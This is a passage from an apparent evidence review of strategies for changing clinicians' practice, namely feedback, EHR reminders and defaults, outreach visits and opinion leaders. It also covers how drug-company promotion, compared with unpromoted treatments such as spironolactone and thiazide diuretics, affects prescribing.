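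The unread reports are probably the more important problem, since a clearer report can't help a team that never opens it. Researchers in Ontario reached a similar conclusion in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, even though the doctors they studied had signed up to receive a report on their prescribing. They assigned 267 nursing home doctors, in 152 groups, to different versions of the report. The versions compared doctors with either the top quarter of prescribers or the median, and counted either the patients who were on high-risk drugs or those who were not.

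Work published in 2026 has moved towards studying how people design feedback. Gallardo-Aviles and colleagues found 49 studies from the previous decade that described the process in detail. The designers drew on 22 theoretical frameworks, and their processes had between two and ten stages. More of these processes included plans to keep the programme going than did models from 15 years earlier. Gallardo-Aviles and colleagues did not assess whether careful design leads to better care, and list that as a question for future research. Barnden and colleagues found the same gap for frameworks in hospitals.

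The Melbourne network's implementation laboratory, run with Monash University and a data company, piloted reports in 21 general practices in late 2025. Of the 30 GPs in the evaluation, 83% thought the reports were likely to improve care, but only 37% gave reading them high or moderate priority. GPs and other staff described improvement as a job for the whole practice, with managers and nurses often extracting the data and calling patients in. This seems to conflict with the Cochrane finding that individual data work better than team data. Both may be true if doctors need to see their own figures and practice managers need the list of patients to call. The pilot did not measure patients' care, so the next phase will have to test whether sending reports to both doctors and managers produces a larger change.

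## Reminders, outreach visits, opinion leaders and defaults

Feedback usually reaches doctors weeks or months after the patients it concerns have gone home. A reminder appears while the doctor can still prescribe the drug or order the test, so it suits doctors who agree with a recommendation but forget it. Doctors who have never heard of the recommendation, or don't believe it, need something else, such as a visit from a trained educator or the example of a colleague they trust. Defaults leave doctors' opinions alone and change what happens when they do nothing.

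### Reminders and decision support

Early results for reminders were encouraging. The paper in which Balas and Boren calculated the seventeen-year delay also reports a pooled analysis of 33 studies of prompts to doctors about preventive care. The prompts raised the share of patients receiving that care by 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.6), with gains ranging from 5.8 points for cervical smears to 18.3 for flu vaccination. Balas and Boren thought vigorous use of prompts could save thousands of lives a year.

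Most reminders now come from clinical decision support, software that checks a patient's electronic record and shows the doctor a recommendation on screen. In a typical trial, all the clinics use the same record system but only some have the prompt switched on. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 such studies with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group that share was 39.4%, so even with decision support more than half of patients went without the recommended care. The same group's 2010 review found a typical gain of less than 5 points.

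The reason the gain more than halved is unclear. The early prompts all concerned preventive care, which is simple to deliver, but that doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the gain was only 5.9 points in the 12 vaccination trials in Kwan's review, about a third of the early figure for flu vaccination. The move from paper to screens doesn't seem to explain it either. Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals*, concluded that paper reminders probably improve care only slightly. The early trials may have benefited from novelty, since a doctor who sees one prompt a day is more likely to read it than a doctor who sees fifty. They may also have been the more successful of the trials that researchers ran.

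Gains also varied widely around the average. In a quarter of the trials in Kwan's review, the gain was 10 points or more, and in one it was 62. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had been getting the recommended treatment, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues concluded that getting a worthwhile improvement is still largely a matter of trial and error.

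Two design features were, however, associated with larger gains. Systems that made doctors record a reason for rejecting the advice gained 4.8 points more than others, and systems that let doctors carry out the recommended action from the alert itself gained 4.4 points more. Trials were not randomly assigned these features, so, as with the features of feedback, they may not have caused the larger gains. The number of treatments an alert suggests may also matter. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* (2025) reports a study of 402 US primary care physicians, in which 62% of those offered two or more alternative treatments chose a better option, compared with 44% of those offered only one.

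### Why doctors dismiss alerts

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 100% of alerts. In some of these studies, every override was appropriate. Safety tests help to explain this. In these tests, hospital record systems raised alerts for 89% of the medication orders that were safe according to guidelines.

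Alert fatigue develops when most alerts are irrelevant. If nine in ten are, a doctor who closes every alert unread saves time and is right nine times in ten, but misses the tenth alert, about a dangerous dose. Adding another reminder to such a system can therefore weaken the existing ones. A trial of the new reminder won't detect that harm because it measures only the care that the new reminder targets. Alert fatigue was mentioned in the design of only 19 of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues included.

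Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems*, found that when clinicians could choose whether to use decision support, they used it at an average of 34.2% of opportunities across 55 studies. Another 388 studies would have qualified for the review but didn't report use, so it is often impossible to tell whether a system failed because its advice was bad or because no one looked at it.

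If clinicians use a system for a third of the patients it covers, in line with Kouri's figure, and it does nothing for the others, an average gain of 5.8 points means a gain of about 17 points among the patients for whom they used it. This is only an illustration, since the two reviews cover different trials and clinicians may use a system mostly when they already intend to follow its advice. But it suggests that getting clinicians to use a system may matter as much as improving its recommendations. Kouri and colleagues found higher use where developers had checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the change, such as the cost of a drug.

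Some doctors read an alert and still reject it. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. A doctor with a very sick patient is worried about the patient getting worse, not about antibiotic resistance in the population, and the pop-up doesn't address that worry. Kwan and colleagues think a hospital programme in which specialists oversee antibiotic use would be more promising.

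### Education and outreach visits

Guidelines, leaflets and lectures are the cheapest ways to tell doctors about evidence, and most of the more expensive strategies include some of them. They work poorly when doctors already know the recommendation or cannot see how it applies to their patient. At a teaching hospital in Atlanta, some medical teams had only written guidelines for antibiotics, while others also heard from specialists by phone or in person about their prescribing. After test results came back, 82% of antibiotic use was appropriate in the teams that heard from specialists, compared with 43% in the others. A gap that large is unusual, and the trial covered a single hospital.

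In educational outreach, also called academic detailing, a trained person, often a pharmacist, visits clinicians at work to change a specific practice. *A pilot study evaluating alternative approaches of academic detailing* credits Jerry Avorn with coining the term in the mid-1980s and traces the method to the marketing departments of drug companies. Avorn and his colleague Stephen Soumerai recommended concentrating on one problem, finding out what motivates the doctor, establishing credibility, inviting objections, repeating the main points and leaving behind a short illustrated leaflet. According to *Knowledge translation of research findings*, a visitor typically has 10 to 15 minutes and tries to get across three messages at most.

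Unlike a leaflet, a visit allows conversation. A doctor who thinks a drug is unsafe for her older patients can say so, and the pharmacist can answer that objection. In a trial described in *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings*, researchers randomly assigned 435 physicians to visits from clinical pharmacists or to written materials. The visits changed prescribing significantly, and physicians who had more follow-up visits changed more. The second result is less reliable if the physicians who agreed to more visits were already more open to changing.

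Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, published in 2007, covers 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. The median improvement was 5.6 points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.0 and 9.0. Prescribing improved consistently, by 4.8 points (3.0 to 6.5). Other kinds of care, such as screening, improved by 6.0 points, but the results varied much more.

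The newest review, *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025), found less consistent results. It identified 118 studies published between 2007 and 2022 and based its estimate on the 36 with the lowest risk of bias. Prescribing improved by a median of 4.0 points, close to the 2007 figure, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3. Of 67 prescribing outcomes, 36 improved significantly. Avorn is one of the reviewers, so they were not neutral about the method, though the improvements they report are modest.

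Outreach visits had very different results in two trials. In Nepal, trained visitors taught primary care providers the guidelines for treating children with diarrhoea in four monthly one-on-one visits of under half an hour each. Adherence rose by 48.5 points. In a Pennsylvania trial involving 828 doctors, pharmacists and nurses visited doctors once each to discuss osteoporosis, and the number of patients tested or treated did not change detectably. The trials differed in the number of visits, the condition and the country, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

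The main weakness of outreach is cost, because each visit takes a skilled person's time. A doctor with 100 eligible patients who improves by 4.8 percentage points treats about five more of them. If visits cost $500 per doctor, to take an illustrative figure, they would add about $100 to the cost of treating each extra patient. Visits also have to continue as doctors move and new ones arrive. Most studies have been about simple decisions that one doctor controls, such as which drug to prescribe, so the results may not carry over to changes that need a whole team.

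### Opinion leaders

Doctors often judge a new finding by what a respected colleague does with it. Opinion leader programmes therefore recruit those colleagues to teach, informally or in small groups. In most trials, researchers find them by the sociometric method, which means asking clinicians whom they turn to for advice and recruiting the people named most often.

Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals*, updated in 2019, includes 24 randomised trials. In the 18 trials that contributed to the main estimate, compliance with evidence-based practice improved by a median of 10.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.5 and 14.6. Most trials were in North America and all were in high-income countries. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

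This is the largest pooled effect among the methods of persuasion, but the method is hard to copy because most of the trials hardly described what the leaders did. One leader may have given a talk, while another may have spent months informally discussing cases and rewriting the ward's standing orders. The reviewers couldn't establish which teaching methods worked best, whether teams did better than individuals, or whether the way of finding leaders mattered. No trial reported costs. A hospital that wants to use the method has to survey its own staff, hope that the people they name support the recommendation, and work out for itself what to ask of them.

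A few outcomes got slightly worse. The reviewers suggest that leaders may have promoted some practices at the expense of others, although differences between the groups at the start could also explain these results.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses another. The University of Pennsylvania's health system twice changed how its electronic records handled brand-name drugs, and the two changes had very different results.

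In the first version, a doctor who searched for a brand name saw only the generic equivalents and had to click another tab to find the brand. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that this raised internal medicine doctors' generic prescribing by 5.4 points. Medical Xpress' *Physicians prescribe less brand name drugs when EHR default settings show* (2014) reports gains of 10.5 points for beta blockers and 4.0 for statins, relative to family doctors whose record system had not changed.

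The second version, introduced in November 2014, added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it blank, the prescription went through as the generic. According to Penn Medicine, the use of generics for ten common conditions rose immediately from 75% to more than 98%. The study had no comparison group, but a background trend is unlikely to explain an immediate 23-point jump.

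The difference between the two designs explains much of why defaults work. The first changed what doctors saw, but a doctor who wanted the brand could still find it. Under the second, the patient got the generic even if the doctor typed the brand name out of habit, so doctors didn't have to read, agree with or remember a message. Doctors who had a reason to prescribe the brand could still do so by ticking a box, and they ticked it 22% of the time for the thyroid drug Synthroid, whose hormone levels differ from the generic's.

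Raban and colleagues reviewed nine other changes to defaults in hospital records, and all nine moved practice in the intended direction. One hospital preselected a platelet count, a blood test, on the order form for patients who had received a platelet transfusion. The share of these patients who had the test ordered rose from 7% to 59.4%. When the researchers undid the change to check that it was responsible, the share fell to 7.5%. Elsewhere, preselected vaccination orders at discharge, together with a reminder on nurses' task lists, raised flu vaccination from under 5% to 36%. The reminder alone had made no difference.

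The fall back to 7.5% also shows that doctors had not learned anything. A default works without learning, which is an advantage in a hospital where staff come and go, because it applies to a doctor on her first day as much as to one who attended the training. The three default studies that followed practice for a year or more found that the effect lasted, but the effects of other changes to the record sometimes faded. One hospital removed the option of ordering a blood test to repeat daily, and the number of tests fell by 8.5% but was back at its old level within a year.

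Raban and colleagues say people accept defaults because rejecting one takes effort and because they assume whoever set it had good reasons. Both explanations apply equally to bad defaults. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing* describes a record system used by English general practices that lists the generic first whenever a doctor searches for a drug by its brand name. For most drugs this saves money. But safety guidance says doctors should use the brand name when prescribing ciclosporin and tacrolimus, which suppress the immune system, and higher doses of the heart drug diltiazem. The system does show a warning, but in a box that is easy to dismiss and also carries other warnings. A rival system returned no results for the generic names, which pushed doctors towards the brands.

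A default can also overshoot. One research team in Raban's review withdrew its new default because it had pushed test ordering to a level that was probably inappropriate. In another study, a hospital preset the number of opioid tablets on discharge prescriptions to 10 or 20, a number doctors had previously filled in themselves. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets did not change. This could happen if the preset number led some doctors to prescribe more tablets than they otherwise would have and others to prescribe fewer.

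The evidence for defaults also comes from weaker study designs than the evidence for feedback or visits. Only one of Raban's 18 studies of changes to hospital records was a randomised trial, and it tested the display of prices, not a default. Few randomised trials have tested defaults meant to reduce unnecessary care, and their results are mixed. A default also affects only the steps that happen inside the record. It can order a vaccine, but a nurse still has to give it and the patient has to accept it, which may be why 64% of patients in the flu study were not vaccinated.

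Within those limits, changing the system works better than persuading people, because doctors have to be persuaded again for each patient, while a default only has to be set correctly once. Generic drugs are a nearly ideal use of defaults, since they are almost equivalent to brand-name drugs and cheaper. Few of the practices in earlier sections suit defaults as well. A preset order for a beta blocker would have reached many of the heart attack patients whose doctors forgot to prescribe it, but doctors who thought the drug too risky for frail patients would probably have cancelled the order.

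### Whether combining strategies helps

Most real programmes combine several strategies, on the reasonable theory that care fails for several reasons. The evidence that combining them works better is mixed. In Rome's review, 68% of prescribing outcomes improved significantly when outreach visits came with another strategy, such as feedback or alerts, compared with 34% when visits came alone. The median gain was 5.4 points for combined strategies and 1.6 for visits alone, a difference that chance could explain. The trials that combined strategies may also have had more money and more committed clinics.

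Trials that add one strategy to another give a cleaner answer, and several of those in Rome's review found no benefit:

- In Ireland, primary care clinics received a mailed report on their prescribing, and some also had a visit to discuss it. The visits did not significantly change prescribing of antibiotics or of drugs that prevent heart disease.
- In Connecticut, nursing homes that received a toolkit, feedback reports and visits used as many antipsychotic drugs as those that received the toolkit alone.
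- In 14 American practices, computer alerts cut prescribing of heavily marketed sleeping pills by about as much alone as with a group teaching session.

A trial in Boston had the opposite result. All 53 doctors had an electronic register of their patients on opioids, and some also had a session with an expert and help from a nurse who monitored prescriptions. Care followed the guidelines 29.1 percentage points more often in the group with this extra support, although early refills did not fall. The nurse probably mattered, because monitoring takes time that a doctor with a full clinic doesn't have.

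Opinion leaders also seem to help when added to other strategies. In trials where both groups got the same strategies and only one also got an opinion leader, the median gain was 7.1 points, but the middle half of the results ran from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 19. The best explanation for these findings is that a second strategy helps when it removes an obstacle the first one left in place. Giving more information to doctors who already have it does little.

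### Comparing the effects

The table puts the pooled results side by side, with feedback included. All the gains are absolute improvements in percentage points.

| Strategy | Evidence | Typical gain | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 177 trials | Median 2.7, mean 6.2 | Middle half 0.0 to 8.6 | Cochrane's 2025 review |
| Prompts for preventive care, before 2000 | 33 studies | Mean 13.1 | Confidence interval 10.5 to 15.6 | Balas and Boren |
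| On-screen decision support | 108 studies | Mean 5.8 | Confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6 | Kwan and colleagues |
| Outreach visits, all kinds of care | 28 studies | Median 5.6 | Middle half 3.0 to 9.0 | Cochrane, 2007 |
| Outreach visits, prescribing only | 36 studies | Median 4.0 | Middle half 0.3 to 11.3 | Rome and colleagues |
| Opinion leaders | 18 trials | Median 10.8 | Middle half 3.5 to 14.6 | Cochrane, 2019 |
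| Defaults in hospital records | 9 changes | No pooled figure | All nine improved | Raban and colleagues |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the interventions. The confidence intervals apply only to average effects, so the narrow interval for decision support does not mean that its effect in a given setting is more predictable than that of outreach. The trials also had different baselines, and researchers who recruit opinion leaders may choose problems with more room to improve.

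The comparison groups differ as well. Opinion leaders working alone beat no intervention by a median of 9.15 points, but they beat other single strategies by 13.8. This is probably because the two figures come from different small sets of trials, not because the other strategies are worse than doing nothing. Numbers in different rows of the table are hard to compare for the same reason, and few trials have compared the strategies directly. The 2007 review found eight that compared visits with another strategy, usually feedback, and the visits did slightly better.

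Publication bias probably inflates all the figures, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes. It may explain why smaller decision support trials showed gains 3.7 points greater than larger ones did, if small trials with disappointing results went unpublished. Small trials may also have closer support from the people who built the system, which would make the larger gains real but hard to reproduce across a country.

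Nearly all the figures measure what clinicians did, not what happened to patients. In the 30 decision support trials that reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. *Electronic health record nudges and health care quality and outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and Katoju, 2024) found that most studies in primary care didn't measure the effect on patients. The evidence on how opinion leaders affect patients was too poor to support any conclusion.

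Even when a treatment is good, a reminder to prescribe it is likely to have only a small effect on patients. If a reminder raised beta-blocker use by 5.8 percentage points among 1,000 heart attack survivors, 58 more people would take the drug. In the older trials, doctors had to treat about 42 people for two years to avoid one death, so the reminder would prevent one or two deaths over that period. A trial of ordinary size could not detect that difference, so researchers usually have to infer the benefit from trials of the treatment itself.

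The inference is much weaker when the measured behaviour is only a record that something took place. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examined prompts for clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from treatment. The prompts multiplied the odds of a documented conversation by 3.3, enough to raise the share of patients with one from 20% to about 45%, though many of the studies were at risk of bias. A note in the record does not show that the conversation was useful or that the patient's care changed afterwards.

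## Commercial promotion and treatments nobody promotes

Drug companies used many of these methods before health services began to test them. Avorn modelled academic detailing on their sales visits, and companies hire respected specialists much as hospitals recruit opinion leaders. But a company does this to sell its own drug, so a treatment that earns nobody a profit gets no such promotion. How much that matters depends on how strongly promotion influences what doctors prescribe, compared with evidence, price or habit.

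### How companies promote drugs

Companies direct most of their promotion at doctors. *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019) puts the industry's American sales force at more than 70,000 representatives. Representatives visit doctors to talk about drugs and often leave free samples. The samples let doctors start treatment at once, and patients who do well on them then need a prescription for the same brand. Companies also pay doctors to give talks over lunch or dinner, using material the companies developed.

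Sponsored education can change which patients doctors think need treatment. Between 1996 and 2001 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, sponsored more than 20,000 pain education programmes and paid more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to attend speaker-training conferences. Its sales representatives also played down the risk of abuse. Schwartz and Woloshin count this among the causes of the opioid crisis.

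Only the United States and New Zealand allow companies to advertise prescription drugs directly to patients. The best evidence on the effects of this advertising comes from a 2005 randomised trial by Kravitz and colleagues, who sent actors on 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors. Some actors described symptoms of major depression, and others described adjustment disorder, which is distress after a stressful event and rarely calls for drugs. The table shows how often the doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

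| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| A medicine of some kind, after a television programme about depression | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name, after an advertisement | 53% | 55% |

Requests therefore reduced undertreatment but also increased overtreatment. Asking for the brand reduced undertreatment less, and increased overtreatment more, than asking a general question did. The trial measured how doctors respond to a request, not how many patients make one because of an advertisement.

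### What companies spend

Schwartz and Woloshin's estimates, in billions of 2016 dollars, cover twenty years of US drug marketing.

| Type of promotion | 1997 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Free samples | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Sales visits | 5 to 6 | 5.6 |
| Drug advertising to patients | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Advertising about diseases, without naming a drug | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | no data | 1.0 |
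| Advertising in medical journals | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The largest figure, for samples, is also the least reliable because it values them at retail price, which is much more than they cost the manufacturer. Two data firms' estimates of 2004 spending on sales visits also differed, at $10.6 billion and $20 billion. Marketing spending grew more slowly than drug sales over the period, falling from 14.7% of US drug spending to 8.2%.

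Newer figures cover only advertising, and the firms that produce them count it differently. EMARKETER's *Pharma marketers spent more than $10 billion on prescription drug ads* reports $10.1 billion across all media in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, cites an advertising trade body's 2025 figures of $18.7 billion for digital advertising alone and $6.9 billion for television. Fierce Pharma's *2026 forecast* quotes another firm's finding that television spending rose by about 16% in 2025, to more than $7 billion, but that figure includes medicines sold without a prescription. Advertising has probably grown since 2016 even after inflation, but these sources can't show by how much.

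Much of the earlier growth followed a 1997 decision by the US drug regulator to let companies mention only the important risks on air and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. The regulator now plans to end that allowance. According to RAPS's *Experts*, describing every risk on air could be expensive enough to amount to a ban on broadcast drug advertising.

### Payments and prescribing

A 2010 law made US companies report what they pay doctors. For 2016 they reported $979 million in payments linked to particular drugs, including $381 million for speaking at company events and $164 million for food and drink. In observational studies, doctors who accept meals, travel or lodging prescribe more of the promoted drug. The link appears even with small gifts and is stronger with larger ones.

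These studies can't prove that the gifts changed anyone's prescribing. Schwartz and Woloshin point out that doctors who already prescribe a lot of a drug may be more willing to accept gifts and visits, and companies have reason to approach them. The stronger link for larger gifts doesn't prove it either, since a company has reason to spend the most on doctors who already prescribe its drug the most.

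Gift bans are a somewhat better test because individual doctors don't choose them. In states that restricted or banned gifts, doctors prescribed fewer new and costly drugs, but those states may also differ in other ways, such as how hard their insurers push generics. Drug companies evidently think promotion works. A 2001 analysis estimated that sales visits returned about $2 for every dollar spent, and $10 for new branded drugs. It measured sales, though, not whether the prescriptions were appropriate.

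### Two heart trials in Canada and the United States

A more direct test would compare a promoted drug with an unpromoted one after good evidence had appeared for both. Two heart trials around 2000 came close to allowing this comparison. HOPE found that ramipril prevented deaths, heart attacks and strokes in people at high risk. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, which relaxes the blood vessels, and its makers were promoting it. RALES found that spironolactone, an old generic, reduced deaths in severe heart failure, and no company promoted that result.

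Majumdar, McAlister and Soumerai (2003), in *Synergy between publication and promotion*, used pharmacy dispensing records from Canada and the United States for 1998 to 2001. They estimated the trend in prescribing before each trial's results came out and measured how far prescribing departed from that trend afterward. They also obtained estimates of spending on sales visits.

| | Ramipril, Canada | Ramipril, United States | Spironolactone, both countries |
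|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on sales visits per doctor, year before publication | $18 | $13 | none |
| Spending on sales visits per doctor, year after publication | $27 | $23 | none |
| Growth in prescribing after the trial | 12% a month | 5% a month | 2% a month |
| Share of the ACE inhibitor market a year later | 30% | 6% | not applicable |

If these monthly rates compounded for a year, ramipril prescribing would nearly quadruple in Canada and rise by 80% in the United States, and spironolactone prescribing would rise by 27%. Majumdar and colleagues concluded that publication alone changes practice modestly and that promotion appears to speed adoption. They advised anyone who wants evidence used sooner to promote it actively.

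The order of the three growth rates fits that conclusion, but the size of the gap between the countries does not fit it well. In the year after publication, companies spent only $4 (17%) more per doctor in Canada than in the United States, and spending had risen by almost the same amount in both countries. Yet prescribing grew more than twice as fast in Canada. Unless doctors are extremely sensitive to a few dollars' worth of sales visits, something else contributed to the difference.

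Several explanations are possible. Canadian researchers led HOPE, so Canadian doctors may have heard about it from people they knew. An American doctor who believed that all ACE inhibitors work alike could have acted on HOPE by prescribing a different one, which would count here as a failure to adopt ramipril. Price and insurance cover also differ between the two countries. *The 10 top prescribed medicines in Germany from 1985 to 2022* attributes ramipril's quick start in Germany partly to its being the cheapest ACE inhibitor on the market in 1991.

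The comparison between the two drugs has its own problems. HOPE applied to a large group of mostly stable patients, whereas RALES applied to a smaller, sicker group who need regular blood tests while taking the drug. Some doctors were already prescribing spironolactone for other conditions, such as liver disease, so even a big increase among heart failure patients would look like a small percentage increase in total prescriptions.

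### Spironolactone in Ontario

Records from Ontario suggest that spironolactone use rose quickly after the RALES trial was published, without a sales force promoting it. *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) linked prescriptions to hospital admissions for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over. The main analysis followed patients who were taking ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure. In 1994, 34 in every 1,000 of them received spironolactone. The rate jumped as soon as RALES appeared and reached 149 in every 1,000 by late 2001, more than four times the 1994 figure.

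The rise also did harm. Spironolactone and ACE inhibitors both raise potassium in the blood, and too much can stop the heart. Hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 11.0 in 2001, and the associated deaths from 0.3 to 2.0. The researchers estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more such admissions (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120) than the earlier trend predicted.

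People in RALES rarely had this problem, as NEJM Clinician noted. The trial strictly limited who could join, and Giordano (2006), in *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure*, warned of the danger to patients whose kidneys work poorly. Ontario's doctors probably gave the drug to many people the trial would have excluded, or didn't test patients' blood often enough. Other changes in heart failure care during those years could explain part of the increase, but its abrupt timing makes spironolactone the most likely cause.

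Deaths from all causes and readmissions for heart failure did not fall significantly, but this is weak evidence that the drug failed, because only about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking it. Even if it cut their risk of death by 30%, total deaths would have fallen by only about 3%, which would be hard to distinguish from other trends.

### The cheap diuretics

ALLHAT, a trial published in December 2002, tested whether newer drugs for high blood pressure were better than an old one. It randomly assigned 33,357 people aged 55 or over to the old drug, chlorthalidone, or to one of two newer and more expensive drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril. Chlorthalidone is a thiazide-type diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove more salt and water. Within six years, 11.3% to 11.5% of each group had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. Heart failure was less common with chlorthalidone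 (7.7%) than with lisinopril (8.7%) or amlodipine (10.2%).

The ALLHAT investigators recommended starting most patients on a thiazide-type diuretic, and a national guideline made the same recommendation in 2003. *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* (Ashton, Khan and colleagues, 2007) reports that at the veterans' hospital in Houston, 90 days of a thiazide cost 63 cents and 90 days of amlodipine cost $63.54. It puts the cost of ALLHAT, which the NHLBI funded, at $102 million.

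Doctors had been moving away from diuretics for years. *Diuretic suggested as initial hypertension treatment* reports that use of diuretics for high blood pressure fell from 56% in 1982 to 27% in 1992. Use of angiotensin receptor blockers, a newer group of drugs, rose from 1% of visits for high blood pressure in 1995 to 23% in 2004, according to *Changes in Antihypertensive Prescribing During US Outpatient Visits for Uncomplicated Hypertension*.

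ALLHAT interrupted this trend but did not reverse it. *Antihypertensive prescriptions for newly treated patients* (2009) followed one large managed care organisation, where the share of new patients starting on a thiazide-type diuretic rose from 30.6% before the trial to 39.4% afterwards, then fell to 36.5%. The initial gain of about nine points is as large as most of the strategies in the previous section achieve, but most patients still started on other drugs. Kent, Shimbo and colleagues (2014), in *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*, later found that the share of older Americans starting on a thiazide-type diuretic fell from 19.2% to 17.9%.

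The NHLBI responded with a three-year, $3.7 million campaign to put the results into practice. *Impact of the ALLHAT/JNC7 Dissemination Project on Thiazide-Type Diuretic Use* (Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2010) reports that 147 trained investigators reached 18,524 doctors. In the counties with the most activity, the share of high blood pressure visits where doctors recorded a thiazide rose from 37.9% to 46.5%. Everywhere else, it changed by about two points, up or down. Pharmacy records showed that thiazide prescribing rose 8.7% in counties with any activity and 3.9% in those with none. National use did not increase between 2004 and 2008.

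The campaign probably helped a little where it was most intense. But it wasn't randomized across counties, and the counties with the most talks may have had more doctors who already sympathized with the trial. Curt Furberg, the first chair of ALLHAT's steering committee, also worked on the evaluation.

I.M. Matters (2010) reports that Avorn praised the effort but objected that it wasn't academic detailing, because the educators spoke to groups rather than to one doctor at a time. The 18,524 doctors met at 1,698 venues, or about 11 per venue, which is consistent with his objection. It is less certain that individual visits would have done much better. Soumerai (2024) describes a trial in which, two years after a single session, the odds of prescribing the recommended drugs were 22% higher than usual with individual visits and 6% higher with group ones, but chance could explain both results.

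Furberg blamed the drug industry, which he said had "ganged up and attacked" the trial (quoted from the New York Times in KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*). Marketing of the newer drugs surely played a part. In January 2003, the head of general medicine at the Houston hospital watched a sales representative promote amlodipine to trainees just before one of his colleagues spoke to them about ALLHAT. The department then banned sales representatives from its clinic.

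Doctors also had respectable reasons not to follow ALLHAT, and these were stronger in 2010 than in 2003. Experts disagreed about the trial's flaws, and Kent and colleagues mention later trials and a pooled analysis that found no substantial differences between the main groups of drugs. Some of the newer drugs became generic, which shrank the older drugs' price advantage. By 2004, 60% of visits at which doctors prescribed for high blood pressure involved more than one drug, so which drug came first mattered less.

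### How much promotion explains

Promotion seems to matter most when doctors are choosing between drugs that do much the same job. Ramipril competed with other ACE inhibitors, and the thiazides competed with several heavily marketed alternatives. Spironolactone, a cheap generic, had no close rival in severe heart failure and spread quickly on the strength of one trial. Doctors also began using dexamethasone, another cheap generic, for severe covid-19 almost at once.

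Promotion is not enough by itself either. Ramipril had only 6% of the American market after a year in which companies spent $23 per doctor on sales visits. Entresto, a newer heart failure drug, was among the three most advertised heart drugs in 2016, but its early sales were slow, partly because insurers were reluctant to pay for it. On this evidence, promotion can speed up a drug's spread considerably, but no study here cleanly separates its effect from the effects of price, insurance cover and the strength of the evidence for the drug. The two-to-one gap between Canada and the United States is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of the small difference in spending.

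### Treatments without an owner

Companies spent $307 million advertising allergy drugs to Americans in 1997 and $35 million in 2016. Over the same period, spending on cholesterol drugs fell from $138 million to $48 million. The campaigns ended when the statins lost their patents and the allergy pills went on sale without a prescription. The drugs worked as well as before, but promoting them was no longer profitable.

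Once a patent expires, several companies can sell the same drug, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of making it. If ten companies share the market equally, one that pays for a campaign gets about a tenth of the extra sales, at a thin margin. Clinical practices that don't involve selling a product have even less commercial support. Nobody earns money when a nurse removes a catheter on time, and in Michigan a university and a hospital association had to promote that practice.

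Companies seeking profit don't reliably promote the best treatments. Schwartz and Woloshin cite a study in which the most heavily promoted drugs were less likely than the best-selling or most-prescribed drugs to be a guideline's first choice.

The organisations that gain from cheap treatments are those that pay for care, mainly governments and insurers, and some of them fund substitutes for drug companies' sales forces. In 1995 the Therapeutics Initiative, an independent group at the University of British Columbia, mailed two letters about blood pressure drugs to every prescribing doctor in the province. *First-Line First?* reports that the share of older patients starting on thiazides rose soon afterwards and then stayed at about 30%, even as evidence for the drugs accumulated. Norway runs an academic detailing programme from a university hospital in Trondheim. *Academic Detailing Compared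 with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing* (Langaas, Salvesen and colleagues, 2024) was written partly by researchers who work there.

These efforts are much smaller than commercial promotion. The NHLBI's campaign cost about $1.2 million a year. For every dollar of that, companies were spending more than $8,000 on sales visits, although their total covers every kind of drug. In 2010 the US agency for health care research planned to support 9,000 outreach visits over three years, according to Community Catalyst's *New study suggests academic detailing improves reliance on clinical guidelines*. If each of the industry's 70,000 representatives saw one doctor a day, they would make 9,000 visits in about an hour of the working day.

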